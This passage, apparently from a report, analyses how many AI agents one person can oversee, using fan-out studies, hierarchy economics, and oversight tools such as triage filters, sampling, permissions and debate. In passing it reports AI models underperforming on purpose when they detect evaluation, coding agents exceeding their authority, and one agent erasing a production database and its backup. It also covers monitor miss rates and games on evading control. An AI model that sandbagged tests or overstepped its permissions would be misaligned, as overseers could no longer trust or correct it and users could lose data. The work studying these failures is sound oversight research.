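After noticing a problem, the operator still has to remember what the robot was trying to do and work out what has happened since. Olsen and Wood expected this effort to grow with the number of robots, as more of them get into different situations. Crandall and colleagues point out that the robot's performance may keep falling while the operator catches up, so the operator has to return before performance reaches the threshold. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this step separately, because mouse clicks show when someone selects a drone but not when they understand its situation.

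A supervisor who trusts agents less than they deserve can handle even fewer of them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated the fan-out people achieved, and their own model predicts that the shortfall grows with the gap between the operator's belief and the robot's ability. Suppose an agent can work safely for 45 minutes but its supervisor always checks after ten minutes. If each check takes five minutes, the supervisor can handle three agents instead of ten.

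### From robots to coding agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured the length of turns, a rough substitute for neglect time. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

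The table applies the formula to these turn lengths. The attention and waiting times are assumptions.

| Turn length | Attention per turn | Waiting per turn | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 30 seconds | None | 2.5 |
| 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 1.75 |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | None | 10 |
| 45 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |

Short turns are typical and long ones are very rare, so ten agents is not a normal workload. Turn length measures how long an agent ran, whereas neglect time is how long a person could safely ignore it. If an agent chooses the wrong approach in the first minute and continues for another 44 minutes, its neglect time is about one minute. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, partly because a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

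Changes in how people use the agent affect both parts of the formula. Experienced users skip approvals more often, which lengthens neglect time because the agent doesn't stop for each permission, but they also interrupt more often, which uses some of the attention they saved. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Harder work can shorten neglect time again. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

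A later analysis by Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so for many of them directing an agent is already a large part of the job. Those who run several agents mostly stay within the range found in the robot experiments. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, write that most engineers at OpenAI could comfortably manage three to five sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what, and productivity fell. Among the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed, running three sessions at once was most common, and personal maximums ranged from three to eight. One person had also delegated small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions, and Graicunas allowed a larger span for work of this kind.

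Better tools can raise the number of agents one person can supervise a little. Long and colleagues built a planning screen, an activity log and a dashboard that highlights agents waiting for input. Sixteen developers completed short sets of coding tasks with and without these tools. With the tools, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised one more agent on average. They did not report feeling significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard can reduce the time an agent waits unnoticed, but the developer still has to read the code to judge it.

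### Leaving agents alone for longer

The easiest way to raise fan-out is to check less often. OpenAI did this with Symphony, a system that gives every open task on a project board its own agent and has people review the results instead of following each session. Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that the number of code changes merged rose by 500% on some teams in the first three weeks. That figure measures output, not quality, and it comes from the team that built the system. They also acknowledge that engineers could no longer correct agents midway, and that some results were not at all what the engineers wanted. Late review is less of a problem for drafts, which people can easily discard, than for actions they can't undo, such as sending an email.

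In the running example, each agent takes a consequential action every two minutes, and a careful review also takes two minutes. If the agents pause for approval of every action, the fan-out is 2. To cover all 20 agents with two minutes of attention each, the reviewer would have to leave each one alone for 38 minutes at a time. An agent takes 19 consequential actions in that time, far too many to review carefully in two minutes. The chance that at least one of them is faulty is about 32%.

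Harm can grow much faster than fan-out, the number of agents one person supervises. With five minutes of attention per agent, doubling the neglect time from 45 to 90 minutes raises fan-out from 10 to 19. Suppose a fault starts at a random moment during the supervisor's absence and doubles in size every ten minutes. By the time the supervisor returns, it will have grown about sevenfold on average after a 45-minute absence and about 82-fold after a 90-minute one. If the fault doesn't grow, the longer absence only doubles the average time before someone finds it.

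Fan-out therefore depends on the standard of performance. Crandall and colleagues note that accepting lower average performance allows a longer neglect time, so a company can raise its official number of agents per person without improving the agents or the supervision. A stricter standard lowers the number quickly. If a fault doubles every ten minutes and needs continuing correction, the whole loop has to take less than about 14 minutes. At five minutes per agent, a supervisor can attend to two agents in that time but not three, so the company would need ten supervisors for its 20 agents.

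## What does a hierarchy of supervisors gain and lose?

A hierarchy lets one person oversee far more agents than they could supervise directly, but each extra layer is another place where instructions and reports can go wrong. If each supervisor has a span of control s, and L links connect the top person to the agents, the hierarchy covers s^L agents. With a span of ten, one link covers 10 agents, two cover 100 and four cover 10,000.

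Four links at that span take 1,111 supervisors: 1,000 on the front line, 100 above them, then ten, then one. Nobody has more than ten subordinates, but the upper layers don't review any of the agents' work. Each front-line supervisor has ten agents, which together take 300 consequential actions an hour at the running example's rate. The supervisor can read 30 of those carefully, so coverage is 10%, and adding managers higher up wouldn't change that. The upper layers coordinate the work, so their value depends on how well the hierarchy passes intentions down and information up.

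### Intentions on the way down

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled how intentions pass down a hierarchy with one number, α, the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In the simplest version, α is the same at every link and losses are never recovered, so control after L links is α^L and control loss is 1 − α^L.

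With 10,000 agents and α = 0.9, the span of control makes a large difference:

| Span | Links | Supervisors | Control at the bottom if α = 0.9 | α needed for 66% control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 3,336 | 48% | 0.94 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 66% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2 | 101 | 81% | 0.81 |

The wide span looks best only because the table holds α fixed. A supervisor with 100 subordinates has a tenth as much time for each as one with ten. Going from a span of ten to a span of 100 replaces every two links with one, so it improves control only if α stays above 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. People who run coding agents lose track at around five, so α is unlikely to stay that high unless the agents need very little attention.

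Williamson also tried letting α fall as the span grows, with α = e^(−ks²). If k is set so that a span of ten gives α = 0.9, a span of four gives 0.98 per link and 89% control at the bottom, while a span of 100 gives practically no control. The narrow hierarchy then has the best control, but it must pay 3,336 supervisors. Mookherjee (2009) warns in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of this literature, that Williamson's result of narrower spans in larger firms seems to depend on this particular formula. Nobody has measured how α changes with the number of AI agents per person, so the right span is unknown.

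Conflicting goals add to the loss, but it would occur even if everyone were diligent and loyal. Williamson relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it in turn. Participants often believed they had passed on everything important. As a firm grows, the person at the top also can learn about the new parts only by knowing less about the old ones.

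Williamson used the model to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Each new layer multiplies the workforce by s but useful output by only αs, so output per worker falls until another layer would add more in wages than in output. Suppose an agent under full control produces $1 of value an hour, work outside the top manager's intentions is worth nothing, and each agent, with its share of the supervisors, costs 50 cents an hour. With a span of ten and α = 0.9, profit rises until the firm has six links and a million agents, even though only 53% of the work is then under control.

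The assumption that uncontrolled work is merely worthless fits AI agents poorly, because they can delete files or leak data. If the uncontrolled share did as much damage as the controlled share did good, the most profitable firm would have two links and 100 agents. The size at which a company stops making money is therefore a poor guide to the size at which its agents become dangerous.

### Do the losses have to accumulate?

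The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors need not accumulate as messages pass down a hierarchy. The description of their model here comes mainly from a critical paper, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015). In that paper's account, the message that reaches one level equals b times the message at the level above, plus a random error, and effective monitoring can push b below 1. If the quantity passed down is the distance from what the top manager wanted, a b below 1 means that each layer removes part of the error it inherits.

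Suppose that each link adds 10 units of error and that monitoring halves the error carried over from earlier links. The total error is 10 after one link, 15 after two and 17.5 after three, and it never exceeds 20, however long the chain. Without monitoring, it would reach 40 after four links and keep growing.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than its original. They are right about a manager whose only source is the message from the layer above, because the data-processing inequality applies. As before, the exception is a manager who has a second source, such as the original instruction or the work itself, and can use it to correct errors that earlier layers made. Whether losses accumulate depends on whether such checks exist and how much of the error they remove. An organization could find out by comparing what top management asked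 for with what the front line believes it was asked to do.

Another remedy is a second chain of command. If two chains make independent mistakes and each delivers an instruction intact 66% of the time, at least one does so 88% of the time, though the recipient still has to work out which version is right. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates hierarchies of three to 11 levels and recommends dual hierarchies for small organizations and mentoring for large ones.

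Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go much further than Williamson. They argue that every organization must eventually become uncontrollable, meaning that those in charge know too little even to diagnose what is wrong. In their simulation, one superior repeatedly asks one completely honest subordinate for information, and each exchange adds a little noise. Poor information leads the superior to ask poor questions, which bring back even poorer information.

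In the first version, the quality of an answer was proportional to the quality of the question, and control varied but never collapsed. The researchers considered this unrealistic, since people in Bartlett-style experiments distort material more when it makes less sense to them. They therefore raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2. This lowers the quality of the answer by only about 2% when the question's quality is 0.9, but by 13% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.1. With this change, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 decision periods in eight of ten runs, and the other two runs collapsed when they continued for longer.

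The researchers write that the model "does not prove anything" and call their conclusion a conjecture. Whether collapse is inevitable also depends on a second number, which is how much quality improves each round from information that reaches the superior regardless of how good the questions are. In the published program, this is only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving noise aside, quality then recovers if it is above about 98.5% and keeps falling if it is below. If the number were 0.075 instead, quality would always recover, even under the strongest noise in the program. The simulation is therefore a weak argument that collapse is inevitable, but a good one for giving supervisors a way to see the work that doesn't depend on their subordinates' answers.

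One of their examples shows how much a missing view can matter. In the 1980s, one of the researchers came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone whose foreign experts could do no useful work because the local government had not supplied transport. They were still there two or three years later. He believes the project's budget reports were probably in perfect order. Headquarters controlled the spending closely but knew nothing about the lack of results.

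### Inspections without warning

If the problem is effort rather than understanding, a hierarchy can in theory grow without limit. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, modelled employees who work only as hard as the risk of inspection makes worthwhile. Employees caught slacking have their pay docked, and those who aren't inspected get full pay. A lone owner can't expand far, because each added worker lowers everyone's chance of being inspected.

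Adding layers removes this limit. Suppose an owner can check ten workers often enough to keep them working, and each worker brings in $10 an hour and costs $6. The owner makes $40 an hour. If the owner instead checks ten supervisors just as often, and each supervisor checks ten workers, then the 100 workers bring in $1,000, the 110 employees cost $660, and the owner makes $340. One more layer raises this to $3,340. Every employee faces the same chance of inspection as in the smallest firm, so nobody works less hard, and the firm can keep adding layers indefinitely.

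Unlimited growth is no longer possible if employees know when somebody is watching, because they then work only at those times. To get ten people to work half the week, supervisors would have to spend a combined five working weeks watching them every week. Those supervisors would need just as much watching, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give. Mookherjee adds that even some scope for surprise inspections makes unlimited growth possible again.

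Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, contested Calvo and Wellisz's result. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider this four-page reply a mathematical refutation, but Mookherjee, writing 28 years later, still sets out the proof and finds that it holds under many changes to the model. The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Surprise inspections can make a supervisor diligent, but a diligent supervisor who has misunderstood the goal will still enforce the wrong one. Calvo and Wellisz's proof therefore does not address the loss that Bartlett's chains illustrate.

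*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combined the two approaches by multiplying the firm's revenue by the effort of every layer. If nobody can work at full effort, the shortfalls compound and again limit the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on the people below.

Supervisors may also collude with the people they inspect. In a model by the economist Jean Tirole, a worker with an easy task shares the resulting bonus with the supervisor, who in return hides the evidence that the task was easy. The owner can prevent this by rewarding supervisors for disclosure, but that costs money. Mookherjee describes one model in which collusion limits a firm's size and another in which it doesn't, because neighbouring supervisors have overlapping territories and check each other's reports.

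AI agents have no wages to lose, so an inspection can influence them only through what developers do afterwards, such as retraining or replacing a model. It may also be difficult to inspect them by surprise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research in which leading AI models detected that they were being evaluated and, in some experiments, deliberately underperformed. If an agent behaves well only during obvious tests, inspections it can detect will miss its misbehaviour. A company can get around this by recording everything and choosing which records to read only after the work is done, since the agent cannot detect a choice that has not yet been made.

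### Information on the way up

Other economists study hierarchies that combine information instead of relaying orders. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors with limited capacity. He judges a hierarchy by the number of managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and carrying out the decision.

Suppose that a company has 10,240 incident reports and wants to find the most dangerous one, and that comparing a report with the worst so far takes a minute. One person would need a week without sleep. In Radner's fastest arrangement, 1,024 managers each reduce ten reports to one, which takes ten minutes. Half of them then pass their result to a colleague, who compares it with their own, and the number of remaining managers halves every minute until one is left. For N reports and P managers, the delay is

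N/P + log₂ P,

or 20 minutes here. Quadrupling the number of managers would save only about five and a half minutes more, since it would shorten the first step by seven and a half minutes but add two rounds of comparison.

In this hierarchy, unlike an ordinary one, the top manager reads raw reports like everybody else and has ten direct subordinates, each of a different rank. A flat organization, in which the top manager alone compares the results of 1,023 subordinates, would need about 17 hours.

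Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, asked what happens if managers make mistakes. They gave every comparison the same chance of going wrong and proved that Radner's tree is also more likely to find the right item than either of the two balanced hierarchies they compared it with. If 5% of comparisons go wrong, their model gives these results for the incident reports:

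| Arrangement | Managers | Delay | Chance of finding the most dangerous report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 7 days | 0.2% |
| One manager above all the others | 1,024 | 17 hours | 1.4% |
| Radner's fastest tree | 1,024 | 20 minutes | 46% |

Extra layers improve the decision in Radner's model, although they make control worse in Williamson's. The difference comes from the number of error-prone steps. In Williamson's model, each added layer is one more step at which an order can go wrong. In Radner's tree, a report has to win at most 19 comparisons to be chosen, whereas the first report a lone reader opened would have to win more than 10,000. Radner's model favors hierarchies, however, because its managers pass the report itself upward, while real managers usually pass on a summary.

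Delay also affects who should decide. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, considers a head office that divides a resource among n shops whose needs keep changing. A head office working alone takes 4 + log₂ n periods to turn new data into a decision, or 14 periods for 1,024 shops. Sharing the work with 32 divisions of 32 shops each speeds up local decisions but slows central ones. Each division can adjust its own shops after nine periods, but the head office's decisions then rest on data that are 18 periods old.

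If a period were a minute and these figures were loop delays, they would determine which level could contain a fault that doubles every ten minutes. Continuing correction can contain such a fault only if the delay is under about 14 minutes. A division, with a delay of nine minutes, could contain it. A head office with no divisions would be right at the limit, and a head office above a layer of divisions would be too late. The front line therefore has to be responsible for fast-growing faults and needs the authority to act without asking.

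### Passing up only the exceptions

Managers can also save time by handling only the problems that their subordinates can't solve. Luis Garicano analyzed the economics of this in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who pass the rarest ones further up. Expertise is expensive to acquire, so an organization does better with a few experts whose time is protected from routine questions.

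Suppose that 10,000 agents take 300,000 consequential actions an hour, handle 99% of them alone and refer the other 3,000 to people. If each person can review 30 actions an hour, the company needs 100 reviewers. If each level resolves 90% of its cases and passes up the rest, ten senior reviewers can handle the next 300 cases an hour, and one person at the top can handle the last 30. The company needs 111 people, plus some slack to keep the queues short. Reviewing every action would take 10,000 people or more.

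The model also predicts that when technology makes communication easier, workers ask more questions and learn less. When technology makes knowledge easier to acquire, workers solve more problems themselves, so each expert can support more of them. More capable AI agents would have a similar effect to easier learning. A small staff could support a very large number of agents, but it would see an ever smaller part of the work.

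This saving depends on people knowing when they can't solve a problem, which is a reasonable assumption for a factory worker with a broken machine. An agent that confidently deletes the wrong files doesn't raise an exception, so the reviewers above it don't find out. Problems can also be lost at each step on the way up. If the agents and the two layers of reviewers each recognise 90% of the serious problems they ought to pass on, only 73% reach the person at the top, who sees a short and manageable list whether or not problems are missing.

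### AI systems as middle managers

A company with 10,000 agents is unlikely to hire 1,111 people to run them. It would probably make some agents supervisors of others, as many systems already do when one agent splits a task among sub-agents. Some of the losses in the older models would then shrink. Bartlett's participants had to redraw the owl from the previous person's drawing, but software can attach the original instruction to every sub-task. It can also keep complete logs, so a person at the top can inspect any action at the bottom without going through the layers between. The simulated superior in van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's model had no such independent view of the work.

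Cheap supervisors would also make narrow spans affordable. If α falls steeply as the span grows, a chain of seven links with four subordinates per supervisor would preserve more of the top manager's intentions than a chain of four links with ten per supervisor.

Even an instruction that is copied exactly can be misinterpreted, because each agent has to decide what it means for its own part of the task. The agent then writes new instructions for the agents below. Tomašev and colleagues expect trouble from what management scholars call the zone of indifference, the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. Current models comply with nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so in a long chain a small misreading near the top can spread to every agent below. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. Every such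 question takes up human attention, so the threshold for asking would have to be set as carefully as any other escalation rule.

Summaries also remain a bottleneck. Even if the logs are complete, one person can read very few of those that 10,000 agents produce, and for the rest depends on what the middle layer chose to include in its summaries. An AI manager can write a clearer summary than a tired human manager, but it still has to leave out almost everything.

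Shared errors may be the largest change when AI supervisors replace people. Suppose that each of 1,000 front-line supervisors has a 10% chance of misreading a new rule. If they are people who make independent mistakes, about 100 teams will go wrong, and comparing them with the other 900 will probably reveal the mistake. If they are 1,000 copies of one AI model with the same instructions, there could be a 90% chance that every team gets it right and a 10% chance that every team gets it wrong in the same way. The average control loss is 10% in both cases, so Williamson's α is the same. But when every copy makes the same mistake, no team stands out, and a second chain of command built from the same model would repeat the error instead of exposing it.

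A shared error is easier to repair once somebody has found it, because one corrected instruction reaches all 1,000 supervisors at once. A company could test how similar different AI models' mistakes are by giving several models the same ambiguous rule before putting any of them in charge.

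## How far can filtering, sampling and AI assistants extend oversight?

In favourable conditions, tools that sort, sample or restrict AI agents' actions can let one person catch about 20 times as many faults. The gain is smaller for unfamiliar kinds of fault, and somebody has to check the tools too.

Stafford Beer, a British cyberneticist, turned Ashby's law into advice for managers in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). A manager can't match the variety of a whole company, so Beer recommended using attenuators and amplifiers. An attenuator reduces the variety that reaches the manager, as when a filter passes on only unusual actions. An amplifier increases the manager's own variety, as when one instruction changes the behaviour of all 20 agents. Beer also proposed an alarm for serious trouble, the algedonic alert (from the Greek for pain and pleasure), which goes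 to successively higher levels of an organization if nobody corrects the problem in time.

### Human variety times gain

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, put Beer's idea into an inequality for companies that run AI agents:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents.

The gain, G, covers everything that extends human attention, including automated triage, summaries and AI-assisted supervision. The condition must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. Telukunta and colleagues want companies to treat any shortfall as a reason not to deploy. The 20 agents in the running example take 600 consequential actions an hour and the reviewer can judge 30, so the gain would have to be at least 20.

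However, counting actions doesn't give a meaningful gain, because a program that discarded 95% of the approval requests at random would also cut 600 to 30 without helping the reviewer catch any more faults. Entropy is no easier to use because, as Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge, the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate. Their entropy version of the condition is H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the overseer's. This always holds because the right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which never exceeds H(O), so even a reviewer who approves everything satisfies the condition.

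A more useful measure of gain would be the harm a reviewer prevents per hour with the device, divided by the harm the same reviewer prevents per hour without it. To calculate this, a company would need to know how often its agents commit faults, how serious those faults are, how many the device misses, how many sound actions it wrongly flags, and how well reviewers judge the actions they receive.

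### Triage

Suppose software checks all 600 actions each hour and sends only the suspicious ones to the reviewer. It catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 3% of sound actions. The reviewer then receives 11.4 faults and 17.6 false alarms an hour, or 29 requests in total. A reviewer who never makes a mistake would stop all 11.4 of those faults, 19 times the 0.6 an hour that random checks would find.

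The load is within the reviewer's capacity of 30 requests an hour, but so close to it that a verdict takes about an hour on average. The queue would grow without limit if the filter wrongly flagged 3.2% of sound actions, or if the agents' fault rate doubled to 4%, which would produce 40 requests an hour.

The filter also lets through 0.6 faults an hour, or about five in an eight-hour day. The reviewer could easily miss more. At the 39% success rate from the silent-defect experiment, about 60 faults a day would get through. Reviewers might do better with a filter, because nearly two in five of the actions they see would be faulty, compared with one in 50 without one, giving them more reason to look closely.

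Claude Code's auto mode is a filter of this kind. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. But the filter's error rates vary widely from test to test. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the oversteps. The full two-stage version wrongly flagged 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the oversteps.

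BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a harder test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich. They gave the agent maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The filter missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly flagged 19.8% of the rest.

If every flagged action went to the reviewer of the 20 agents, these error rates would have very different results:

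| Filter | Requests an hour | Average time to a verdict | Faults missed in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 29 | 1 hour | 5 |
| First stage, Anthropic's test | 61 | Grows without limit | 6 |
| Both stages, Anthropic's test | 12 | 3 minutes | 16 |
| Maintenance tasks | 119 | Grows without limit | 78 |

The second stage makes the workload manageable by dismissing alarms, including some genuine ones. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed cases, so the true rate could be from under 10% to about 30%. The real workload would be lighter than the figures in the table, because an agent usually finds a safer route after a block. Anthropic returns a session to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

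Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives little evidence that people catch what the filter misses. The filter let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those (5%). They did better on the commands that the filter blocked, stopping 15%.

### Agents that report their own confidence

A filter can also use an agent's own confidence in its answer. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Their method, READY, accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the others to a clinician. It uses half the cases to choose the threshold and the other half to check whether people and AI together meet a reliability target.

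GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. About 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five confidence levels, which gave the method so few thresholds to choose from that it sent every case to a person.

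No clinicians took part in the comparison. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90% of the time, so no arrangement could be more than 90% accurate. With a target of 85%, every system needed reviewers to check more than 90% of cases. This is partly because the method adds a margin of five percentage points when choosing the threshold, which effectively raises the target to 90%, the accuracy the assumed reviewers achieve alone.

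Comparing models at a single reliability target can also be misleading. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax M3 at the same target, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative. This happened because the closest threshold available for Qwen gave much more reliability than the target required.

### Random checks

Random checks can find faults that neither the filter nor the agent flags. If a share p of actions are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A reviewer who finds no faults in n checks can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below roughly 3/n.

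A reviewer who did nothing else could make 240 random checks in a day. If none of them found a fault, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 1.25%, which allows up to 60 faults among the day's 4,800 actions. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 checks with no faults found, or more than 12 working days. If the reviewer recognised only 39% of faults, the bound after a day with no faults found would be 3.2%.

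Sampling cannot be relied on to catch rare but serious faults. If one action in 100,000 leaked the customer database, the agents would cause a leak about every 21 working days. The reviewer checks one action in 20, so would miss an average of 19 out of every 20 leaks.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose sampling an AI company's research to check whether the people responsible understand it. Independent auditors would select pieces of the research and ask those people to explain them without help from AI. A failure would halt any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of the pieces would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits, so they recommend looking for warning signs as well. Their main worry is a general loss of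 understanding, which would affect enough of the research for sampling to detect.

Sampling can also test a filter, but slowly. In the triage example, about one in 950 of the actions the filter clears is faulty. The reviewer has time for roughly one extra check an hour, so finding one missed fault would take about 119 working days on average.

If the filter began to miss half of all faults, the reviewer would get 24 requests an hour instead of 29, and the average time to a verdict would fall from an hour to nine minutes, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard. A reviewer who used the spare time for random checks would find the first missed fault after about two working days, by which time about 90 would have got through. Planting known faults is a faster test, but it covers only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of.

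### Totals and averages

A manager can also watch totals instead of individual actions. This works well when errors are independent, because they partly cancel out. Suppose each of the 20 agents pays customer refunds and makes a random daily error, typically about $100 in either direction. The total is then typically off by about √20 × $100, or $447, so a sudden rise of $2,000 would stand out.

If all 20 agents misread the refund policy and overpaid by $100, the total would be $2,000 too high. The manager would notice this only by knowing independently what the total should be. As with identical AI supervisors, comparing the agents with one another wouldn't help. Even a weak link between agents' errors greatly reduces the benefit of averaging. With a correlation of r between any two agents, an average over n agents is only as precise as one over

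n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. If r is 0.1, 20 agents are worth about seven, and no number of agents is worth more than ten.

Averages can also hide failures that happen together. Suppose a company has 20 agents, and each breaks down on 2% of days. If the breakdowns are independent, at least one agent breaks down on about every third day, and the company gets plenty of practice at dealing with it. If the agents all break down together, all 20 fail on one day in 50 and nothing goes wrong on the rest. The average is the same, but the second group would probably look safer for weeks.

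One failure can also cause others. If each failure triggers k more on average, and k is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) in total, counting the first. That is two when k is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If k is 1 or above, failures can spread through the whole system. Telukunta and colleagues warn that large cascades can become more likely while the averages still look healthy. In their hypothetical example, an agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and records this in a shared memory. Other agents read the record and lock accounts. The human team then gets thousands of plausible tickets with no sign that they share one cause, while the dashboard shows every agent working normally. Managers would need to see which agents share information, which a total doesn't show.

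### Permissions and refusal by default

Filters sort actions an agent has already chosen, whereas permissions remove some choices beforehand. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that AI agents differ from earlier software because they can devise courses of action that no designer specified. Even so, their permissions, interfaces and computing power limit what they can do. An agent with read-only access to a database might use the data in many ways, but nobody has to check whether it will delete any of it.

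The limit is tightest when agents may do only what somebody has allowed. A list of permitted actions fails when the work requires something that nobody anticipated. This is usually less dangerous, but more annoying, than the failure of a list of banned actions, which doesn't stop a harmful action that isn't on it.

Suppose tighter permissions cut the 600 consequential actions by a third without changing the share that are faulty. The filter in the triage example would then send 19 requests an hour for review instead of 29. The average time to a verdict would drop from an hour to under six minutes, and the filter would miss about three faults a day instead of five.

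Agents will need some of the permissions they lose. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested software that predicts which permissions a task requires and withholds the rest. One version withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Another did so in 11%, but left more risky permissions in place. An agent that lacks a permission it needs has to ask for it or fail. If the 20 agents together started 40 tasks an hour and asked the reviewer whenever they lacked a necessary permission, the first version would add about eight requests an hour and push the average time to a verdict back up to 27 minutes. With the second version, the average would be ten minutes.

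Restrictions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which isolate an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but demanding because someone has to configure each new capability. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who are repeatedly refused by mistake may turn off the protection or grant much broader permissions. Users already loosen approval requirements in a similar way. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve some commands automatically, and many of the rules would allow almost anything.

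Clear instructions also help. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the instructions contained an explicit declaration of consent. When the researchers removed the declaration from otherwise identical tasks, it exceeded its authority 17.1% of the time. But an instruction works only if the agent follows it, whereas permissions enforced by software hold even if the agent misunderstands. The paper also mentions an agent that erased a company's production database in 2026, along with the backup stored beside it. If the agent had lacked access to the backup, the company could have used it to restore the database.

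### AI systems that help people judge

Scalable oversight methods help people, or weaker AI systems, supervise more capable AI systems. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In recursive reward modelling, AI evaluators supervise other evaluators in a chain that ends with human judgement. Process reward models assess each step of reasoning, not only the final answer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use. Assessing steps works well in mathematics, where each step is right or wrong, but open-ended work often has no such standard.

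A debate seems to be safer than a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites several experiments in which judges were less accurate with one adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, than with two opposing debaters. When the advisers were human, many mistakes occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A reviewer who asks an agent to explain its own work is in much the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

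Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play against each other in four games. A "Guard" tried to maintain control and a "Houdini" tried to evade it. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, as in chess, so that

P(Guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

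where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. Equal players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once more ability no longer helps.

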